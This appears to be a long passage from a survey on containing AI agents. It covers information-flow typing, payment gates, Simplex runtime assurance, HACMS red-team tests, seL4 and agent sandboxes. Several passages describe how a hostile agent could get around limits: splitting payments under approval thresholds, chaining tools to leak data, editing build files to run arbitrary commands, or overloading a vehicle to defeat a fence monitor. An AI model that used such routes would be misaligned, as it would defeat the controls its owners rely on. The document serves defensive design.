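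Static types are less restrictive. A compiler checks the text of a program, which determines all the program's possible runs, so it can rule out leaks that no monitor of a single run could detect. TACIT's purity check protects a wrapped secret this way. Odersky and colleagues also had to close several other routes for leaks. Their restricted version of Scala forbids features such as unchecked type conversions, which could make the compiler lose track of a capability. Errors could also reveal a secret, since a program could fail only when the secret has a certain value. Forbidding errors would be impractical, so TACIT catches each one while the program runs and turns it into an ordinary value, which it can wrap like the secret.

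Types enforce secrecy only in part. TACIT leaves timing channels open and protects only data that somebody has marked as secret. If a colleague quotes the owner's highest price in an ordinary email, the agent can read the price and pass it on. "Reveal nothing" is also too strict, because suppliers cannot bid without seeing a description of the work. Somebody therefore has to decide what to release. TACIT's design includes an operation that opens the wrapper for holders of a special capability, which the agent does not have.

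Secrecy is hardest to protect when the agent's model has to read the tender in plain text. Acharya and Gupta propose giving each piece of data a security label and refusing any tool call whose arguments have a higher label than the recipient's clearance. But once a model has read a secret, anything it writes may depend on that secret. Acharya and Gupta consider it intractable to trace this influence in detail through a model and list it as an open problem. The cautious solution is to label everything the model writes afterwards as secret, which blocks nearly as much as Schneider's two-state monitor. The owner would do better to have one agent read the tender and another, with no access to it, deal with suppliers.

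### Sorting the maintenance agent's limits

Moon and Varshney use the term "boundary-enforceable" for rules about the requested action, its arguments, the resulting event and the system's state. They explicitly exclude properties such as truthfulness, which depend on what a message means. Their definition and Schneider's conditions together give a fairly clear way to sort the owner's limits.

| Limit | What a checker needs | Can the boundary enforce it? |
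|---|---|---|
| Spend at most 5,000 euros a day | requested amount and running total | Yes |
| Record every payment in the ledger | power to hold a payment | Yes, if the agent can work without an immediate receipt |
| Pay approved invoices within 30 days | power to make payments itself | Yes, if the bank is available |
| Reveal nothing about the tender | knowledge of other possible runs | Only through a stricter rule or information-flow control |
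| Pay only genuine invoices | knowledge that the supplier did the work | No, though it can check related records |

For the last limit, the gate receives an amount, a supplier and perhaps a copy of the invoice. A false invoice can match a genuine one in all of these and differ only in whether somebody actually repaired a pump, which no proof about the gate's code can establish.

The owner can replace the rule with one about records. The gate could require a purchase order signed by the owner and a confirmation signed by the site's storekeeper, and refuse any amount above the one in the order. It can check all of this exactly. It would block an invoice invented by a stranger, and also a second payment for the same order if it keeps a list of paid orders. But a storekeeper who signs without looking, or a supplier who delivers a faulty part, can still cause a wrong payment. The limit depends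 on the people who create the records as well as on the gate, and the agent must have no way to sign for them.

### When permitted actions add up

Several permitted actions can together produce a result the owner wanted to forbid. Suppose the owner must approve any payment above 1,000 euros. An agent could pay one supplier 900 euros five times in a day, 4,500 euros in total, without asking for approval or reaching the daily cap. The owner can prevent this by having the gate add up the day's payments to each supplier and require approval when the total passes 1,000 euros. This rule is still a safety property, because the gate only needs to store more information about past payments.

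If the site pays from two bank accounts and each has its own gate with a limit of 5,000 euros, the agent can spend 10,000 euros. Schneider showed that when several monitors watch the same program, together they enforce all of their separate policies, so adding a monitor never weakens the others. Here, though, those policies are two separate caps. To enforce a single cap, both gates have to use the same running total and update it in one step, and a gate that can't reach the total has to refuse payments. The owner could instead give the gates fixed shares, such as 3,000 and 2,000 euros, as when an agent splits a purse.

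Other combinations involve different tools, such as reading a private file and then emailing it. For these, Acharya and Gupta propose a table with an entry for each pair of tools, which sets whether the agent may use the second after the first. Each entry is "allow", "deny" or "audit".

Such tables are easy to check but grow quickly. Twenty tools make 400 ordered pairs, and 8,000 ordered triples if a forbidden result takes three steps. The rule also applies only within one recorded sequence of calls. An agent could read the file, save a summary in its notes and send it in a later session. Labels that stay with the data handle this case better, if the notes keep the labels.

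Acharya and Gupta also define a property called privilege boundedness, which they expect to prevent such chains. It requires that an agent's effective permissions never exceed those that it and its tools hold. But an agent that may read files and send email stays within its permissions when it does both, so this property does not seem to prevent the leak. They have not built their design, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to prove in general that a combination of secure tools is secure.

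State and sequence rules help only with combinations that somebody has anticipated. A gate that adds up payments by supplier won't detect that three suppliers belong to the same person unless its records include their owners.

### Is containment incomputable?

Some critics consider containment mathematically impossible. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues made the best-known argument for this in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They reasoned that a superintelligent machine could run any program, so strict containment would require a procedure that can tell whether a given program will harm people. They showed that no such procedure exists, using a proof similar to that of Harrison and colleagues.

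1. Suppose a procedure *H* takes any program and correctly answers whether running it would cause harm.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Build a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* finishes, does something harmful. Assume that running *T* is harmless in itself.
3. The new program causes harm if and only if *T* finishes on *I*.
4. *H* would therefore tell us whether any program finishes on any input, which no algorithm can do.

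The proof is sound, and it applies to any judge that is a program, including a superintelligent one. But it rules out only a judge that classifies every program correctly. A gate that refuses by default doesn't have to classify programs, because it permits a short list of actions and refuses everything else, including many harmless actions.

Schneider's analysis supports this reply, because forbidding more runs can never break a safety property. A monitor that enforces a stricter policy therefore also enforces the original one. The strictest monitor permits nothing. The payment gate is much less strict, but it only has to compare the requested amount with what remains of the 5,000 euros, however capable the model is.

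The reply works for limits on specified effects, but it doesn't show that the permitted effects are harmless. A payment of 500 euros to an approved supplier could be part of a harmful plan, and whoever writes the list of permitted actions has to judge that risk and may get it wrong. Refusing by default also blocks some useful work. The theorem matters again once the list includes "run this program", because the gate would then have to determine the program's effects or leave them to another form of containment.

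### Narrow tools and useful agents

Developers often give agents a shell tool, which accepts any command that a user could type, so its argument is in effect a program. A verified gate on that tool guarantees little about the outcome, so the owner has to rely on whatever confines the shell.

A list of permitted commands helps only if each command is narrow in what it can do. Odersky and colleagues mention `git diff`, which shows changes to files, and `sbt`, which builds Scala programs, as examples of suitable commands. But `sbt` carries out build instructions stored with the project, so an agent that can edit those instructions can run almost any command. The guarantee for a tool like `sbt` therefore depends largely on the sandbox around it.

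The mechanism that confines the shell can enforce only limits expressed in terms of the resources it manages, such as which files the agent can open, which channels it can use and how much memory it gets. Schneider similarly argued that operating system concepts are so coarse that a policy written in them often only approximates what the owner wants.

It is less clear how much usefulness an agent loses when its tools are narrow. TACIT made small gains on customer service tasks, for which a developer can list nearly all the necessary actions in advance. The definitions for each of the two businesses took only a few hundred lines. TACIT scored slightly lower on programming problems, and Odersky and colleagues suspect this is because habits of using a shell are awkward to express through their library. However, the library still offered shell operations in that test, so the small drop doesn't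 show how much a coding agent would lose without them.

An owner can combine the two kinds of tool by giving the agent a shell where mistakes do little harm. The maintenance agent could analyse vibration data with any program it likes, in a compartment that contains a copy of the data and has no network connection or credentials. It would still have to request payments through `pay(supplier, amount)`, where the gate can enforce an exact limit. If the agent repeatedly needs a narrow tool it doesn't have, the owner can add one, such as `reschedule(order, date)` for moving a repair to another day. Each new tool needs its own conditions in the policy and its own cases in the proof, and the owner has to consider what the agent could do by combining it with its existing tools.

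## Limits on physical actuators

The site's fence is harder to enforce than the daily payment cap because the vehicle service has to estimate position and speed from sensors, while the payment gate keeps an exact running total. The vehicle also keeps rolling after the service orders a stop, whereas money stays in the account when the gate refuses a payment.

Refusing a command can also do harm. A halted program does nothing more, but a drone falls if its motors stop, and a vehicle that stops on a level crossing could be hit by a train. If the agent has asked to steer around a person, blocking the command could cause the vehicle to hit them. A monitor for an actuator therefore needs its own safe action to substitute for a blocked command, and it has to start that action early enough to work.

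### The distance needed to stop

Suppose the vehicle is heading straight for the fence at its top speed, *v* = 4 m/s. Its brakes slow it by *a* = 2 m/s², and they take hold after a delay of *t* = 0.25 seconds. The delay covers the sensor reading, the wait for the monitor's next check, the calculation and the response of the brakes. The vehicle travels *vt* during the delay and *v*²/2*a* while braking, so it needs

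*D* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 1 + 4 = 5 metres.

The monitor must act while the vehicle is at least 5 metres from the fence. If it acts at 4 metres, the vehicle will stop a metre outside the fence.

Sensor errors enlarge this margin, because the monitor has to assume the worst case. If the true speed may be higher than the measured speed by *q*, and the position may be wrong by *p*, the vehicle needs

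*D* = (*v* + *q*)*t* + (*v* + *q*)²/2*a* + *p*.

Each row of the table adds one problem to the row above.

| Conditions | During the delay | While braking | Position error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sensors, dry ground | 1.0 m | 4.0 m | 0 | 5.0 m |
| Position may be wrong by 1 m | 1.0 m | 4.0 m | 1.0 m | 6.0 m |
| True speed may be 0.4 m/s higher | 1.1 m | 4.8 m | 1.0 m | 6.9 m |
| Wet ground halves the braking | 1.1 m | 9.7 m | 1.0 m | 11.8 m |

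Old readings have the same effect as wrong ones. If a satellite receiver reports the vehicle's position once a second and no other sensor updates it between reports, the last known position can be off by another 4 metres by the time the next report arrives.

A fixed margin of 11.8 metres would put much of a small site out of reach. The monitor can instead lower the permitted speed as the fence gets closer. At a distance *d*, and with exact sensors, the vehicle can still stop in time if

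*v* ≤ √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*.

That gives 4 m/s at 5 metres, about 2.4 m/s at 2 metres and 1 m/s at half a metre. An engineer can prove that the monitor's code applies this formula correctly. But the formula assumes the brakes achieve 2 m/s², which depends on their wear, the load and the ground, so somebody has to measure it.

### The Simplex architecture

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) gave this approach a general form, which engineers call the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) summarises the design as switching between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one.

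Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* introduces the idea with sorting. Suppose programmers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't do the same for a fast one. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the list but not change any item, then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, even if a person does the sorting in place of the fast program.

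Commands to a machine are harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a particular command is the right one. Sha's answer is that the monitor doesn't need to know. It only has to establish that the simple controller could still recover after the command. For the maintenance vehicle, the design has these parts:

- an untrusted controller, which proposes a speed and direction;
- a trusted controller, which brakes;
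- a monitor, which predicts where each proposed command would lead;
- a switching rule, which decides which controller drives.

Let *R* be the set of states (positions and speeds) from which the trusted controller can stop the vehicle inside the fence. The monitor passes a command only if the vehicle will certainly still be in *R* at the next check. Otherwise the trusted controller takes over and keeps control until the vehicle is well inside *R*, so that control doesn't switch back and forth at the edge of *R*. If the vehicle starts in *R*, it never crosses the fence, whatever the untrusted controller proposes. The proof is the same induction used for the payment cap.

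According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or the trusted controller, that the trusted controller runs on time, and that it works correctly despite all the faults the designers have allowed for. A separation kernel isolates the complex software and can reserve processor time for the trusted controller.

Braking is enough for a ground vehicle, but an aircraft has to keep flying. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the simpler one can handle.

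### Monitors for learned controllers

Runtime assurance is the engineering term for Simplex and other designs that check a controller's commands during operation. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) combines runtime assurance with isolation. A hypervisor divides one small computer into two virtual machines. The first runs ordinary Linux with internet access and contains a neural network that steers a rover along a corridor. The second contains the monitor, the safe controller and the connection to the motors. The second machine measures distances with a laser scanner and ignores the camera, whose distance estimates are less accurate.

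The monitor defines three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outer zone limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, and one in the middle zone limits it to 1 m/s. An obstacle in the inner zone stops the rover until a person allows it to continue. The rover slid on the smooth floor, so Nesti and colleagues set the zone distances by experiment. They tested these distances by driving the rover at a wall at nearly 3 m/s, its top speed. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the time one scan takes.

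Nesti and colleagues also simulated an intruder who doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover finished the course without a safety stop. But they had made the side zones small, because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. They justified this partly by the network's normal limit of 1 m/s, but a margin that protects against an untrusted controller should not depend on how that controller normally behaves, and the simulated intruder had removed the limit.

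Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) show in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* how much a vehicle's actual behaviour can differ from what was proved about it. Their delivery robot must stay within 1 metre of its path. They calculated in advance the set of states from which a conventional path-following controller would bring the robot back without breaking that limit. Every 0.05 seconds, a monitor predicts the effect of the untrusted controller's command and switches to the conventional controller if the robot might leave this set.

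Looking one step ahead was enough in a simulation that used the same equations as the calculation. The simulated robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres in 4,000 runs with a deliberate steering fault. The physical robot behaved very differently. The table combines its results for three circular paths and three arrangements of trusted controllers.

| Monitor looks ahead | Largest deviation | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit |
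|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 s | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip, so the monitor needed a longer look-ahead to compensate. Jäger and colleagues found the necessary length by experiment, so the evidence for the physical robot's safety is experimental, although the underlying calculation is rigorous. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the monitor also kept a controller trained by imitation within 0.42 metres of the path on a realistic route. Its checks took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time available.

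The monitor uses a series of points along the path to estimate how sharply it bends. A longer series reduces needless interventions caused by sensor noise, but it can make the monitor underestimate a sharp bend and intervene too late. Jäger and colleagues accepted this compromise and used the longer series on the physical robot.

Other designs use a safety filter instead of switching away from the learned controller. The filter replaces each unsafe command with the closest safe one. Jäger and colleagues object that filters can make commands switch rapidly back and forth near the edge of the safe set, which wears out the motors, and that conflicting constraints can leave a filter with no safe command to choose. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) adds that corrections can put a learned controller in situations unlike its training examples, and proposes training on more varied demonstrations.

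Filters have become common for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models issue actions in batches, less often than the robot's control system needs them, so *VLPSA* (2026) checks each action in a batch separately. The filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) protects objects near a robot arm, but it relies on one learned model to name the hazard and another to locate it, which makes both models part of the trusted computing base. If they fail to detect a glass, the arm may hit it even though the filter's mathematics is correct.

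### HACMS and the drone at DEF CON

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested isolation on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ended in 2017. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, describes the work on two of them, a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Each had a flight-control computer and a mission computer, which handled the camera and communication with the ground.

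| | Quadcopter | Little Bird |
|---|---|---|
| Mission computer | seL4 | seL4 |
| Flight-control computer | eChronos, a small verified system | VxWorks, a commercial system without a proof |
| Untrusted software | camera software on Linux | camera software on Linux |
| First attack, before the changes | succeeded easily in several ways | succeeded within an hour |

According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the Little Bird flew with seL4 on its mission computer in July 2015. The engineers also rewrote critical code in a language that rules out memory errors, and generated the system's configuration from a model they had checked for unwanted connections.

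A red team of professional attackers tested the aircraft at the start and after each of three 18-month phases. Fisher says in *DARPA’s HACMS Program* that the attackers had the source code and documentation and attended design meetings. In later tests they could also run their own programs, with administrator rights, in the Linux partition that held the camera software. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that they had six weeks to attack the Little Bird and could not get out of that partition or disrupt anything outside it. They failed again during a flight with two test pilots aboard.

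Cofer and colleagues report that the red team found no exploitable vulnerability in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft. The red team concluded, slightly more cautiously, that the aircraft resisted "most forms of attack". This is good evidence for isolation, because the team had far more information and access than most intruders would. But the team was a small group of people working before today's AI agents existed, and nobody has published a similar test with thousands of agents.

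In August 2021, DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON security convention to take over the quadcopter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that nobody succeeded, although they had access to the camera software. They could crash that software or its virtual machine, but this did not affect the drone's link to its ground station. The organisers had disabled flight for safety, so the challenge tested the separation between programs, not how the drone behaved in the air. It provides less evidence than the six-week attack by people who had the source code.

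HACMS also assumed that an authorised user may issue any command, including one that destroys the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues considered this right for a military vehicle. The design therefore protects the aircraft from its camera software but not from its pilot. An AI agent that drives a vehicle is in the pilot's position, so the design would not protect the vehicle from the agent either.

Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) address that gap in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*. They assume an attacker controls the ground station and can send correctly formed, authenticated commands. Their design uses seL4 to separate the network software from the flight software, and a monitor between them checks every command. The monitor can, for instance, reject a setting that is within its permitted range but dangerous in combination with others. It detected all three kinds of harmful command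 they tried.

These tests ran in a simulator. The average delay in delivering a message rose from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds with one flight-control program and from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds with another. A vehicle moving at 4 m/s travels about 2 centimetres in the extra 5.9 milliseconds.

Amorim and colleagues also describe a case where refusing a command could cause a crash. Their monitor releases the parachute only under the conditions in the manual, but a skilled pilot might deliberately release it outside those conditions to slow the aircraft before a collision. They accept this risk because unskilled or hostile operators are also dangerous, and because engineers can adjust the rules. Simplex handles such cases better if the trusted controller can avoid the collision itself, but that controller is then more complicated and harder to prove correct.

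### CASE: checking an untrusted planner

A later DARPA project, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), is closer to what an AI agent needs. In *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale*, Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2022) describe a surveillance drone with unverified mission-planning software. They moved the planner, unchanged, into a Linux virtual machine on seL4 and placed small verified components around it.

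1. A gate accepts messages only from ground stations that have recently shown that their software is unaltered.
2. Three filters discard badly formed messages before they reach the planner.
3. The planner produces a flight plan.
4. Another filter discards the plan if it is badly formed.
5. A geofence monitor raises an alert if the plan enters a forbidden zone or leaves a permitted one, and a second monitor raises one if the planner stops responding.
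6. The remaining software divides an accepted plan into waypoints for the flight-control computer.

Engineers write a precise contract for each filter and monitor. A tool then generates the code and proves that the compiled program matches the contract. Another check confirms that the model of the system contains no route around a filter, which is effect exclusivity within an aircraft. These proofs would not change if the planner were a language model.

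The geofence monitor checks a plan, so it can reject a bad route before the aircraft moves. But wind or a steering fault can push an aircraft off a correct route, so it also needs a monitor on its actual motion. Even with both checks, the maintenance vehicle could stay inside the fence and still run out of battery in front of a fire exit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most monitors check for immediate dangers such as collisions, and proposes also checking whether a command leaves the vehicle enough of its remaining budget to complete its mission.

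Product engineers with no background in formal methods then used the CASE tools to add a secure gateway for wireless tablets to a laboratory version of the CH-47F helicopter's avionics. They finished on time and within budget. But the more complex monitors needed more processing time than expected, and nobody had updated seL4's proofs for that hardware.

Collins Aerospace (2025) has since run its software for coordinating several drones, without modification, in a virtual machine on seL4. The system completed a surveillance mission in a simulation that included the real computer hardware.

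### What carries over to language-model agents

The results on isolation apply almost directly, because a kernel treats an agent's software like any other program. The division of labour in Simplex also applies almost directly. *GURU* (2026) uses it in a hierarchy where learned agents make proposals, a rules engine accepts or rejects them, and validated algorithms, such as one that detects and avoids other aircraft, provide the trusted alternative. The maintenance agent could work similarly. Its language model would request `drive_to(pump_3)` but never send commands to the motors. An ordinary navigation program would plan the route, and the fence monitor would check the motion many times a second.

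The definition of safety is much harder to transfer. Position, speed and braking describe nearly everything that matters for the fence, and physical equations predict how they will change. No comparable equations predict whether an email will mislead a customer or a configuration change will break a service. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes this comparison for agents that propose changes to cloud systems. Its gate strictly enforces the approval procedure, but the judgement that a change is safe is still probabilistic.

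Some physical rules are just as hard to state. A fence can be defined by coordinates, but a rule against damaging anything requires a list of everything that could break. *LabGuard* (2026) translates written laboratory rules into checks on a robot's actions, such as one that blocks transfers that would mix incompatible chemicals. That check works only if the system has accurate information about what is in each bottle. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) cites a system that bases its rules on a model of the robot's surroundings and cut unsafe actions from over 90% to under 2.5%. That is a large improvement, but a 2.5% failure rate would be unacceptable in a fence monitor.

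Digital limits have the advantage that refusing a request is usually safe. The exceptions are tasks that an agent can leave half finished. For example, if a monitor stops an agent while it is moving a database to a new server, the service may stay down. The owner therefore needs a tested procedure for restoring the old server. This procedure acts as the trusted controller, and the monitor should allow each step of the move only while the procedure would still work.

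The physical assumptions are also more likely to fail with an agent that has its own aims than with a faulty controller. Jäger and colleagues injected faults at random moments, whereas a hostile agent could wait until the monitor's model of the vehicle is wrong. An agent that decides what the vehicle carries could also lengthen the braking distance by loading it more heavily, without sending a forbidden driving command. The monitor therefore needs its own measurement of the load, or a margin that assumes the heaviest one. A mechanical speed limiter helps in every case, because halving the top speed to 2 m/s reduces the stopping distance from 5 metres to 1.5.

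## Adoption, cost and upkeep

A limit on an agent is useful only if the agent's owner can afford to install it and leaves it switched on. Capability systems have been used commercially since 1983, but few organisations have chosen them. Many of the tools that confine agents in 2026 use ordinary Linux features, which nobody has proved correct.

### Capability operating systems

KeyKOS, the capability system that Hardy's company sold, shows that the design can work in production. *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, by Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, reports that development began in 1975 at Tymshare, which needed to keep customers who didn't trust each other apart on machines that ran around the clock. The system entered production on an IBM mainframe in January 1983. A later version of its kernel had about 20,000 lines of C and could run in as little as 100 kilobytes of memory.

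KeyKOS saved the state of the whole machine, including running programs, to disk every few minutes, and after a power cut it restarted from the last saved state. Its makers report that several machines ran for more than three years without losing their state. At a trade show in 1990, they pulled the plug whenever visitors asked, and the system was working again within 30 seconds of the power returning.

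KeyKOS never became a general-purpose system. Bill Frantz, one of its original developers, recalled in a mailing-list reply to Schnabel's *Questions about KeyKOS* (2019) that it ran only custom-made applications, each on its own real or virtual machine. Shapiro, who led work on its successor, EROS, added that this family of systems never had enough applications for a sensible comparison with others. The years of uninterrupted service are therefore good evidence of reliability, but not of how well the design handles many programs that change every week.

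Shapiro, Smith and Farber (1999) found in *EROS* that basic operations, such as sending a message between programs, generally took about as long as on Linux, so slow performance does not explain why EROS stayed small. In June of that year, Shapiro reported that the system had minimal applications and still needed the software for connecting to the internet.

Ted Ts'o, a Linux developer, explained the difficulty on the Linux kernel mailing list that month. In a pure capability system, the call that opens a file also needs a capability, so existing Unix programs stop working. A compatibility layer can run them, but inside it they get none of the benefits of capabilities. The alternative is to persuade every programmer to rewrite their software. Linux, by contrast, had spread quickly because it could reuse existing Unix tools. KeyKOS ran Unix programs that way, and the maintenance agent's Linux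 system on seL4 is the same compromise.

KeyKOS and EROS also had a technical weakness, which Shapiro described in the 2019 discussion. All messages were blocking, so a sender had to wait until the receiver was ready. For example, when a user presses the keys that pause output to a terminal, the program reading the keyboard has to tell the program writing to the screen to stop, but if the writer is busy, the reader has to wait. Coyotos, the successor to EROS, added a signal that could interrupt a busy program, and it supported several processors. Shapiro (2025), in *ELF keepers*, recalls that much of this work had not reached anyone outside the project when it stopped. The most durable result of EROS may be its formal model of access control, which Shapiro (2004), in *Retrospective on the EROS Secure Operating System*, lists as one of the system's two main novelties.

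Capsicum adds capabilities to FreeBSD, a free Unix-like operating system, so that existing software doesn't all have to be rewritten at once. A program starts with ordinary Unix permissions, opens the files and connections it needs, and then enters "capability mode". After that, it can use only what it already holds or what another program gives it. The University of Cambridge Computer Laboratory's *Capsicum for FreeBSD* states that Capsicum was an optional experiment in FreeBSD 9.0 and has been part of the standard kernel since 10.0. That probably makes it the most widely installed of these systems, but a program benefits only if its author has adapted it to use Capsicum.

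Adapting a program can take substantial work. The FreeBSD Foundation's *capsicum internship* describes a plan to restructure syslogd, the program that collects log messages from the whole system. This is feasible because syslogd's configuration file lists the resources it will need. A program is harder to convert when the resources it needs become clear only as it runs, and an AI agent is an extreme case of this.

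Fuchsia, an operating system that Google wrote from scratch, also passes capabilities explicitly between its components. It had far more money behind it than the others, and about 400 people worked on it in January 2023. In July 2023, 9to5Google reported that Google had laid off more than 20% of them and dropped its plan to use Fuchsia in smart speakers. Google's Nest Hub smart displays still ran it. Development continues, and Fuchsia's release notes (2026) for version F29, dated 7 January, list changes for smart displays and other products.

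According to these accounts, the systems stayed small because they lacked applications, because adapting old software was expensive, or because a company changed its plans. The absence of security failures from these reasons is mildly encouraging for the design, although a system with few users also attracts few attackers. Ts'o's objection is weaker at the boundary between a model and its tools, because most of that software is new. TACIT, for example, needed only a few hundred lines of definitions for each business it served.

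### Certified separation kernels

Separation kernels had a buyer that capability systems lacked, because governments wanted to process secret and public information on the same machine. In 2007 the US National Security Agency published a protection profile for separation kernels, which is a list of security requirements that a laboratory could evaluate a product against. It was meant for systems that hold valuable information and face skilled, well-funded attackers.

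In 2008, INTEGRITY-178B, a kernel that Green Hills Software had developed for aircraft, became the first to pass the evaluation. It reached EAL6+, the second-highest of seven levels on an international scale. The evaluation included a formal proof that a model of the kernel keeps data separate, but people checked by hand that the model matched the code. seL4's proof, completed in 2009, covered the C code itself.

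The agency withdrew the profile in 2011 after concluding that meeting it did not, by itself, give enough confidence that a larger system built around the kernel would protect national security information. Anjana Rajan, a former White House cyber official, raised the same problem in her keynote at the 2026 seL4 summit. In the abstract published by the seL4 Foundation, she warns that a system can remain unpredictable even when every component behaves exactly as proved.

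Certification of one version also doesn't cover everything sold under the same name. Heiser notes critical vulnerabilities in three commercial systems: INTEGRITY, QNX and Lynx. Each name covers several versions and much software outside the kernel, so his list does not show that the separation certified for INTEGRITY in 2008 ever failed. Such flaws have not prevented adoption. Nils Brand of Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute, told the summit that more than 275 million cars contain QNX.

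The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is creating a new reason to verify kernels. It sets security requirements for digital products and will apply in full from December 2027. Authorities will presume that a product complies if it follows an official standard. The draft standard for operating systems, EN 304 626, originally did not mention formal verification, so the makers of a verified kernel would have received no credit for the proof and would still have had to supply weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors.

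June Andronick, whose company Proofcraft sells verification work, proposed three additions to the standard, on functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality. The drafters accepted all three, though the standard was not yet final when she described them. The additions are listed among the measures manufacturers can take to meet the requirements, so a manufacturer can apparently use a proof for this but doesn't have to.

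The organisers of a panel at the same summit described a deadlock that recognition alone may not break. Investors will not fund better verification tools until there is a market, the market will not grow until authorities require verification, and authorities will not require it until the tools improve.

### seL4 in service

seL4 has more commercial users than earlier research kernels of its kind. The Chinese carmaker NIO has used it in its own operating system, SkyOS, since it launched the ONVO L60 in 2024, and has since extended it to other models. According to Heiser, it also runs in a voice system for communication between aircraft and the ground and in national security systems. The research aircraft described earlier added tests by professional attackers, which these commercial products have not matched in public.

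Britain's National Cyber Security Centre began studying seL4 in 2016 and has since worked on several products and systems based on it. The agency also helps pay for seL4's verification. In the United States, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Air Force Research Laboratory have created satellite software on Magnetite, a secure operating system built on seL4.

The satellite project has a practical answer to Ts'o's objection. Robbie VanVossen of DornerWorks, an engineering company, described running an operator's entire existing flight software in a virtual machine, then moving its applications out one at a time. The satellite has a complete working system at every stage, and less critical software can stay in the virtual machine permanently. VanVossen was reporting on development work, not experience in orbit.

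Heiser attributes seL4's slow adoption to the difficulty of building on it. He calls it "the assembly language of OSes" because developers have to add every ordinary service themselves. Few people have the expertise to design a good system on it, and most successful projects have either worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates of their university. He expects ready-made operating systems such as Kry10 OS and LionsOS to remove this barrier, though he has an interest in LionsOS because his own group develops it.

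Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10 puts more of the blame on the formal methods community. In his summit abstract, he criticises it for promising too much, making tools that are painful to use, and staying in the laboratory instead of supporting customers.

LionsOS makes seL4 easier to use by fixing most decisions in advance. A designer assembles a system from small modules and decides which of them may communicate, and the tools handle the capabilities. This works well for the maintenance site, where the four compartments never change, but less well for an owner who wants to start a new, narrowly limited helper for each work order.

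Guangtao Zhu's Carrels, presented in 2026, addresses that need by extending LionsOS with compartments that a system can create, move and destroy while it runs. Zhu reports low overhead in preliminary tests, but also found that a poor design can add a lot of overhead to memory allocation because the program handles capabilities during every request. Preparing the capabilities in advance removes most of that overhead.

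Another UNSW project runs Windows in a virtual machine on seL4, which would let an owner isolate office software that has no Linux version. The system runs on x86 processors, where seL4's proofs do not cover virtual machines.

An owner also has to keep seL4 up to date. Releases 15, 16 and 17 each required changes to programs that use the kernel's interface directly, and the seL4 Foundation recommends installing the latest release because it contains security fixes. The proofs for an old version still hold, but the faults in its unproved code also remain. Updates are especially expensive in certified equipment, where a change can require a new assessment. ABB, which makes control systems for power grids and railways, is evaluating a design based on seL4 that lets it update less critical software without affecting the certified functions that run alongside.

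### What agent builders use in 2026

Coding agents have different needs from cars and satellites because they run on developers' own computers and may start dozens of short commands a minute. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool for this work that needs no administrator rights. The tool combines existing Linux features in about 7,000 lines of Rust.

Sandlock divides a policy into two parts. The Linux kernel enforces the rules that are known before a command starts, such as which folders it may read. A separate supervisor program handles decisions that depend on what the command does, such as which internet address it contacts. The supervisor copies the address out of the command's memory, checks the copy and opens the connection itself, so the command cannot substitute another address after the check. If neither part can enforce a rule reliably, Sandlock refuses the operation.

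A developer can also divide a task into stages with different permissions. One stage might read private data but have no network access, and pass its result to a second stage that can use the network but cannot open the data. Sandlock limits what each stage can access but does not inspect what passes between them.

The table gives Wang and Zheng's approximate start-up times. They describe benchmarks only for Sandlock and Docker, so the other three figures are rougher.

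| Mechanism | Start-up time | Protection from the host's kernel faults |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms | none |
| Firejail and bubblewrap, two older process sandboxes | 30 ms | none |
| Firecracker, a small virtual machine | 100 ms | separate guest kernel |
| gVisor, a container with its own user-level kernel | 200 ms | partial |
| Docker container, without administrator rights | 300 ms | none |

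An agent that runs 30 commands a minute, each in a new container, would wait about 9 seconds of every minute with Docker, or less than 0.2 seconds with Sandlock. Many developers avoid the delay by keeping one container open for a whole session, but then a harmful command can affect every later one.

Once a program is running, the differences in speed depend on what it does. The database Redis handled about 75,000 requests a second both with and without Sandlock, and about 76% as many in Docker. Sandlock's checks on network traffic added 35 microseconds to a short exchange of messages that normally takes 20, but this delay would be unnoticeable in a call to a language model that takes a tenth of a second or more.

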